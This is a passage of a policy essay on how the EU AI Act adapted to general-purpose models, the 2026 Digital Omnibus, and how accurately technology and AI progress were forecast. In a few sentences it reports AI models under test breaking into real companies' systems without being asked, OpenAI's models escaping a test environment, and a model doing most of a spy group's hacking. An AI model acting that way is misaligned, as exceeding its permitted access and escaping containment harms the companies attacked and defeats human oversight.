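Researchers who disagreed about much else supported this change. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* announced a brief with more than 50 signatories, whose lead writers included Timnit Gebru, known for her work on biased face recognition. They were mainly concerned about harm that models were already causing. The Future of Life Institute was more worried about catastrophe, but also wanted developers to have duties.

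In October Spain, which held the Council presidency, proposed stricter rules only for "high-impact" models. Google warned in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) that thresholds might be poor proxies for risk in such a young field and that hasty changes could have unintended effects. About 15 associations had already asked negotiators to focus on high-risk uses, as Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023) reports.

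France, Germany and Italy mounted the most serious opposition in November. Their governments argued that the Act was meant to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and they preferred self-regulation for foundation models. France and Germany also had young companies, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, that hoped to compete with OpenAI. In July, Brakel and Uuk (2023) had addressed such concerns about competitiveness in *FLI Position Paper*, arguing that Europe's place in AI would depend on investment in computing power, data and talent rather than on regulation.

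### Two tiers for models

Negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, and the Act came into force in August 2024. The developer of any general-purpose model must document it, give the companies that build on it the information they need, follow a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training material. Most open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties. These rules help the recruitment start-up somewhat, but it still has to do its own work to comply with the Act.

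A second set of duties applies to models with **systemic risk**, meaning capabilities great enough to affect public health, security or society across the Union. Their developers must test them (including by simulated attack), reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about 30 times as many as GPT-3's.

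The European threshold is a tenth of the American one and equals the one Anthropic recommended to American legislators in 2026. It is also easier to adjust, because the Commission can change it without a new law unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can also put a model that falls below the threshold in the stricter group because of its abilities or number of users. DeepSeek's December 2024 model would fall below the threshold but might still be put in the stricter group on those grounds.

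The duties on models have applied since 2 August 2025 (Osborne Clarke, *European Commission to clarify providers' obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025), but the Act delayed the Commission's power to impose fines for another year. A voluntary code of practice, finished three weeks before the duties began, explains how developers can meet them. Its safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Apart from manipulation, these are similar to the dangers in California's SB 53. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

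### The Digital Omnibus of 2026

Most of the rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late, and businesses complained about the burden. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the amendment to 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Systems on the Annex III list now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028.

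This reversed the order in which the rules were expected to apply. By December 2026, the rules legislators added after ChatGPT had applied for 16 months, while a company selling the recruitment tool still had a year before its main duties began.

The Omnibus also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Early that year, users of xAI's chatbot Grok had made large numbers of sexual pictures of women without their consent. The Commission had considered deepfakes in 2021, but mainly as a problem of deception, which labels can address. Labelling a fake sexual picture does not help the woman it depicts once people she knows have seen it.

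### Whether the Act absorbed the surprise

These events can support the view that regulating uses of AI was short-sighted. The Commission promised a future-proof law, but less than three years later legislators had added what CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre on regulation, calls a parallel regime for models. Haber (2024), in *I advised the EU on its landmark AI Act*, recalled that most discussions had concerned narrow systems for tasks such as diagnosis and credit, and described the rules on generative AI as a relatively small addendum. Haber runs an AI security company and might gain from stricter rules, but Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* also describes most of the Act as dealing with systems that have one or a few purposes.

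CERRE finds that the chains of companies behind AI products are already more complicated than the Act was designed for. One firm may publish a model, another retrain it, a third build an agent on it and a fourth sell the agent to a hospital. Adding a category for models to the Act did not settle how these four firms should divide the work of complying with it.

There is also evidence that the Act adapted well. Legislators agreed on a text about a year after ChatGPT's release, partly because they could reuse existing provisions on documentation, testing and incidents. The US Congress had no comparable bill under way when ChatGPT appeared, and four years later it had still not passed a law on frontier models. The nudification ban also came within a year of the scandal over Grok.

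The Act's amendable lists contributed little to these changes. The Commission could use them to add a new high-risk use in an existing area, but not to create duties for a model with no particular use. It also could not ban nudification apps on its own authority. In both cases the legislators changed the Act itself. They could include general-purpose models in 2023 because, by luck, they were still negotiating. If they had adopted the Act in the summer of 2022, they would have needed an amendment to cover those models.

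An amendment could have been quick, since the Omnibus became law about eight months after it was proposed. But the Omnibus postponed deadlines and banned an unpopular product, which is easier than designing rules for models over the objections of the EU's three largest economies. The criticism is therefore fair when applied to the 2021 proposal, though the Parliament and the Council deserve most of the credit for adapting it. Gstrein (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, expected the Act's success to depend on enforcement and on the EU's ability to keep adapting.

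### Regulating uses or regulating models

Some critics think the legislators should have regulated only how AI is used. Three weeks before ChatGPT's release, Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, accepted that models like GPT-3 deserved attention but thought the EU was focusing too narrowly on a new type of model and neglecting how companies deploy high-risk AI. After the release, Wolff and colleagues, who regard AI as a tool whose effects depend on how people use it, feared that excitement about one chatbot would lead to hasty and burdensome rules. Governor Newsom gave much the same reason for his veto in California.

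These critics have a strong case on discrimination. Even if a developer tests its model thoroughly, a recruiter can write instructions that disadvantage older applicants, and only someone who examines the finished recruitment tool will notice. The Omnibus postponed these checks, so concern about models has not so far led to better protection for job applicants.

The case for regulating uses is weaker when the fault lies in the model. The Future of Life Institute warned that a single flaw could affect hundreds of applications. If 300 companies build products on a biased model, rules for uses require each company to look for the bias, though probably none can remove it. The developer can correct it once for all of them. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes how the arrival of generative AI forced lawmakers to reconsider how to divide responsibility between developers, providers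 and deployers.

Rules on how AI is used do almost nothing to stop deliberate misuse. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack is not selling a product, has no provider's duties and will ignore a ban. The developer is the only company the law can easily reach before the harm happens. Rules on use also fail when a model causes damage during a test, as several did in 2026, because nobody has yet put the model to its intended use. The final Act only partly covers such damage, since it excludes much of the research and testing done before a product reaches the market.

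## Whether policy could have foreseen more, and whether it should have acted

The Commission's officials could have tried GPT-3 before they proposed the AI Act. Legislators in 2016 had no such product to try and would have had to predict it. Researchers who have tried to measure how often such predictions come true have found rates from under 10 per cent to more than 70, and much of the difference comes from how they score the predictions.

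### How often technology forecasts come true

The most encouraging figure is an average accuracy score of 0.76 out of 1, reported in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti, two officials of the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 forecasts about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from works of the 1990s, one of which was a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Between four and ten senior army scientists scored each forecast. A forecast earned full marks if a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use anywhere in the world. Forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about guns, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65.

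Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues used a stricter rule in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). They counted a forecast as right only if the event missed the predicted date by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that date. Only 14 per cent of their long-term forecasts passed. Carie Mullins, one of the team, later applied the same rule in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) to forecasts about population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could check 435 of them. About 35 per cent were right.

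If someone in 1996 had predicted a robot scout for 2020 and an army had one by 2008, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as fully correct, because the robot existed by 2020. Mullins's rule would count it as wrong, because the robot didn't arrive within about seven years of 2020. Kott and Perconti's rule suits someone deciding which research to fund, but a legislator also needs to know roughly when the robot will arrive.

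Mullins also compared forecasting methods. The table leaves out two groups with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend, with figures | 80 | 48% |
| Extending a trend, without figures | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

The poor record of expert panels comes almost entirely from a single 1964 RAND study, which supplied 60 of the 61 expert forecasts. The method may be poor, or that study may have asked unusually hard questions. The advantage of forecasting from trends is more plausible, and AI had trends to extend. In 2018 Amodei and Hernandez documented the growth in training computation, and in January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model's loss falls smoothly as computation grows. Anyone could have extended these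 trends, but neither showed at what point a model would be able to write a phishing email or advise a beginner on laboratory work.

Famous futurists have done about as well as Mullins's documents, or much worse, depending on who judges them. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Eight judges later found about 45 per cent of the forecasts accurate, including business use of computers but not human hibernation. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concluded from the wording of their book that Kahn and Wiener had expected 90 to 95 per cent to come true.

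Luke Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy, which funded research on AI risk and also commissioned Mullins's study. Its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and wanted to answer the objection that nobody can see that far ahead. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports on predictions that researchers scored for him, taken from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers and nearly all made at least 30 years ahead. Isaac Asimov was right 44 per cent of the time, Arthur C. Clarke 47 per cent and Robert Heinlein 32 per cent. On predictions the researchers rated as difficult, Clarke was right 58 per cent of the time and Heinlein 6 per cent.

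The programmer Dan Luu checked predictions by futurists from Wikipedia's list and rated Ray Kurzweil's 7 per cent accurate and Michio Kaku's 3 per cent. An admirer had scored the same Kurzweil predictions at 86 per cent. Luu found that people who knew one industry deeply had much better records, but had picked those people from memory, which favours forecasters who turned out to be right.

### Why vague claims are hard to score

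*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that past forecasts teach us little, partly because forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Vague forecasts are hard to score. In one of the paper's examples, a 1964 forecast said that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A scorer has to decide how many robots are many and whether a chess computer has a high IQ. It is easier to score a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000, since the true figure was about 370. It is also usually impossible to tell how hard a forecast was, because nobody asked ordinary educated people the same question at the time.

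How scorers treat vague claims can change the result a good deal. Karnofsky's percentages leave out 69 predictions judged ambiguous or nearly right. On that basis the three writers together were right 44 per cent of the time, but the figure falls to 37 per cent if all 69 count as wrong.

Most early official texts on AI, such as the European Parliament's remark about machines surpassing people "in the long-term", are even harder to score. The survey by Grace and colleagues was an exception, so Levermore could score it.

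All these studies also start from a list of predictions, so they cannot count the inventions that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their work. It matters a great deal here because the early AI proposals failed mainly by omission. A legislator could have made ten correct predictions about drones and driverless cars and still written nothing that applied to a general-purpose model.

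Policy also depends on a technology's effects, which people predict less accurately than the technology itself. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found this by comparing American predictions with what happened. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true, and experts did no better than anyone else.

### What forecasters expected of AI

Sceptics about AI forecasts often point to the boasts of the 1960s. In a separate study of past AI predictions, Muehlhauser (2016) found that the optimism was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that popular accounts exaggerate it. Herbert Simon famously predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work and in services that need face-to-face contact. In 1970 *Life* magazine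 quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

Muehlhauser also gives the figures from Michie's poll of 67 computer scientists on how long it would take to build a machine at adult human level. The largest group, 42 per cent, expected it to take more than 50 years, while 32 per cent expected 20 to 50 years and 27 per cent expected 20 years or less.

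A better test of what a well-advised government could have known comes from a tournament held between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The 169 participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with proven records in forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to the scores that language models went on to achieve:

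| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the people with the best forecasting records underestimated it more. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, including those on subjects other than AI.

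A minister who asked for the best available forecast in October 2022 would therefore have heard that such rapid progress was unlikely, and blaming that minister for being surprised would be unfair. But a 7 or 20 per cent chance is worth preparing for if preparation is cheap, and governments had done little to prepare.

### Collingridge's dilemma in 2016 and in 2022

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to any new technology. Early on, people can still steer it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know the effects, companies have invested in it, customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) says this dilemma may be more apparent in AI than anywhere else.

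The year 2016 fits the first half of the dilemma well. OpenAI was a new non-profit, and no company earned money from large language models. A law that made developers test such models before release would have cost almost nobody anything, so few lobbyists would have fought it. But nobody could have drafted it well. Google's researchers had not yet published the transformer, and a legislator who wanted to regulate future AI would probably have written about robots, as the European Parliament did.

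By the autumn of 2022, AI had become harder to regulate, but its effects were still largely unknown. Businesses had built products on GPT-3, anyone could download Stable Diffusion, and ten trade associations were asking the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of its AI Act. Criminals had probably cloned a few voices, but nobody disclosed a hacking campaign run mostly by an AI model until three years later.

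Steering AI also proved easier than the dilemma suggests. The EU agreed on duties for model developers about a year after ChatGPT's release. An AI company replaces its best model within months, so a new rule can apply to the next one, whereas a city built around the car takes decades to change. Models with public weights are the exception, because nobody can recall the copies.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that they could easily correct later, rather than rely on better prediction. On that advice, a government in 2022 had good reason to ask for reports and tests, which it could drop if they proved pointless. It also had reason to scrutinize the release of a powerful model's weights more closely than a model that its developer could still withdraw.

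### The case for early rules

Bommasani and colleagues borrow the term "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report. A government that acts on thin evidence may choose useless or unnecessary measures, but if it waits for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capability may leave no time to act. Bommasani and colleagues respond by broadening what counts as evidence. Nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do terrible damage, and simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries can also inform a law before anyone is hurt.

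They add that tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and that oil companies knew more about climate change than they told the public. They do not accuse AI companies of the same conduct, but conclude that outsiders need to be able to check companies' claims. Most of the measures they discuss, such as published safety information, access for outside testers and reports of harmful events, would produce evidence for later laws. They also want policymakers to ask how much risk a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines.

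*How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), argues more broadly for preparing early. It lists five elements: shared values, information about where the technology is going, early consultation, adaptable regulation and international cooperation. For example, a regulator might let a company test a product under temporary legal exemptions and use the results to decide which rules to change. Few people would object to any of this, but the list does not settle the hard question of how much evidence of danger a government should need before imposing a duty that companies do not want.

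People who agree about the danger can still disagree about an early testing rule, because they may differ on how much of the danger it would prevent. Suppose the rule costs companies $50 million, and there is a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $10 billion while it is in force. If the rule would prevent one such catastrophe in five, it saves $100 million on average and is worth having. If it would prevent only one in twenty, it saves $25 million on average, which is less than it costs.

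### Permissionless innovation and the history of the internet

Opponents of early rules often cite the internet as an example. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that a particular one will do serious harm. He argued that courts and existing laws can deal with most problems as they appear. On this view, early rules do the most harm by keeping people from building useful products, a loss that nobody sees.

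The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, applied similar reasoning to the draft of the California report in 2025. The draft had described a missed opportunity to make the internet secure, which the group's reviewer dated to about 1975 and called bad history. There was no internet protocol in 1975 and hardly any personal computers, and the reviewer argued that regulators would have guessed wrong about most of the later problems, while telephone companies would have used the rules to protect their revenue. The reviewer thought that people could anticipate a new technology's effects for three or four years at most.

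That is a good objection to asking why nobody regulated chatbots in 2016, but it is much weaker for 2020 or 2021. GPT-3 came out in June 2020, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first propaganda operations to use OpenAI's models all followed within four years. Clarke and colleagues were asking the Commission to look at most four years ahead.

The reviewer also wrote that frontier models had changed little, because malware and voice cloning existed before them, and that governments should regulate particular uses such as flight control. This position was defensible in early 2025 but is hard to maintain after a year in which models under test broke into real companies' systems without anyone asking them to.

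The internet's history supports the permissionless approach only where early failures are small enough to learn from. In 1988 the Morris worm, the first program to spread widely across the internet by itself, disabled several thousand computers. Their owners cleaned them within days, and the US government funded a centre to coordinate responses to later attacks. Waiting for a serious AI failure before regulating would do little harm if the first one were that limited, but California's law is about failures that kill more than 50 people.

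### Leicht's argument against what models did by 2026

In December 2024, Anton Leicht, a policy researcher who accepts that the dangers are real, made a more political case for patience. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) argued that safety advocates had used the attention that followed ChatGPT to seek laws against things that did not yet exist, such as models that could assist large cyberattacks, make bioterrorism easier, or deceive and escape their users. To win support, advocates had to describe vivid disasters, and when those failed to arrive, officials would be slower to believe the next warning. Opponents would also organise easily, because companies would feel the costs of such laws at once while nobody's life would noticeably improve.

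Leicht thought this had already happened with pathogens. Some decision-makers had come to see the danger as more urgent than the evidence justified, and when studies suggested that current models gave limited help, the advocates lost credibility. He would have put the effort into building and protecting the AI safety institutes, which had met little resistance and could speak with authority once the dangers were clearer.

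The interval Leicht was counting on was short. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and one of them outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test, as Bommasani and colleagues report. In May Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were necessary. These findings suggest that the warnings about pathogens were a year or two early rather than false, though they come from tests and not attacks. Leicht's argument also depended on cyberattacks coming later than they did. Within two years, a group of spies had used a model to do most of their hacking, and OpenAI's models had escaped from a test.

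The damage to credibility does not seem to have lasted either. Within two years of Leicht's article, California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws on frontier models. Even SB 1047 helped somewhat, because when Newsom vetoed it, he asked for the California report that later guided SB 53.

Leicht was right about much of the politics. He warned that Biden's executive order was at risk, and Trump revoked it seven weeks later, though the American institute survived under a new name. The laws that passed were milder than the one that failed. OpenAI asked for a stronger law only after its own models had broken into another company, which suggests that real incidents persuade people more than forecasts do. SB 53 was written before the Hugging Face hack, and its reporting rule did not cover it.

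He acknowledged that his argument would be less persuasive if capabilities jumped suddenly, without smaller accidents first as warnings. Smaller accidents have happened, which supports him on that point. But an institute that depends on developers' goodwill can only advise, and advice would not have made OpenAI secure its test environment. The record supports having both an institute and duties on developers, with early duties limited to testing and reporting.

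### Why accurate warnings went unused

Some of the early warnings were good, but governments did little with them, partly because nobody had a lasting duty to act on them. The White House's 2016 request for progress reports from companies was only a recommendation, and in 1995 Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on new technologies.

Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, observed that forecasting questions about AI were rarely tied to a specific decision. Modern forecasting research, by contrast, began as a way to improve American intelligence reports, which officials used directly. The probability that a model will reach some score by 2025 helps a minister only if someone has already decided how to respond if it does.

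People who warned about these problems also could not point to anyone who had been harmed. Benifei and Tudorache's idea of putting text generators on the EU's high-risk list drew wide attention only when they repeated it after ChatGPT's release. By then millions of people had used a chatbot, though the argument was no stronger.

Officials and journalists often distrusted the people who gave the warnings. Those who worried most about advanced AI included self-taught theorists, philosophers and employees of the companies building it, and the field had a reputation for failed promises. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews admits to having thought that several acquaintances who staked their careers on AI early were making a bad bet, and asks what to learn from the mistake. As Matthews notes, being right about the importance of AI does not make someone right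 about its dangers. But officials could have better judged whether to believe the warnings if they had checked these people's earlier predictions rather than their credentials.

These explanations have a limit, because the good forecast is easy to identify only in hindsight. In 2022 an official also had confident reassurances to choose from, and the superforecasters' low estimates were among the most respectable.

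### Methods now in use and their records

Forecasting tournaments are the only current method with much of a record on AI. Besides the one in 2022, Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of questions in 2019 from Metaculus, a forecasting website. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of the 111 questions had an answer by June 2023. Because each question has a date and a rule for settling it, people can find out how wrong the forecasters were and in which direction. But such questions suit test scores much better than social effects.

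A policy Delphi uses anonymous rounds, like the Delphi studies of the 1970s, but aims to bring out disagreements about policy rather than produce a single forecast. In 2024 Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people to join one on European AI governance. Twenty-nine took part, only 12 of them in both rounds, and hardly any came from industry. The panel worried most about the concentration of power, disinformation and discrimination, and several members said they were less concerned about long-term threats to human existence.

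The experts thought the policies they most wanted, such as a larger role for citizens, were among the least likely to happen. They also agreed that whether a law stays useful depends more on its implementation and enforcement than on its scope or technical details. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules in 2026 supports this, since even a well-drafted duty has no effect until it applies. The experts also rated a statement that new bodies such as citizen panels "will be established in the EU", but it gave no date, so it could never be clearly proved wrong.

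The Long Run Institute and the American research organisation RAND used backcasting at a one-day workshop in Washington in June 2024. In backcasting, people imagine a good future and work out what steps could have led to it. The 12 participants, including two former members of Congress, started from two scenarios of a flourishing world in 2045. To keep their thinking realistic, they also studied three historical cases: machines that replaced workers, the spread of electricity and similar technologies, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth century.

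Workshop participants discussed monopoly in AI, more flexible regulation and international cooperation. These subjects follow quite closely from the historical cases the organisers had chosen, and the organisers had set aside doomsday scenarios from the start. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) presents the workshop as a pilot and recommends that later ones measure whether the history helps. Organisers could do this by giving half the groups the historical cases and the other half only the scenarios, then asking people who did not know which groups had the cases to judge the resulting policies.
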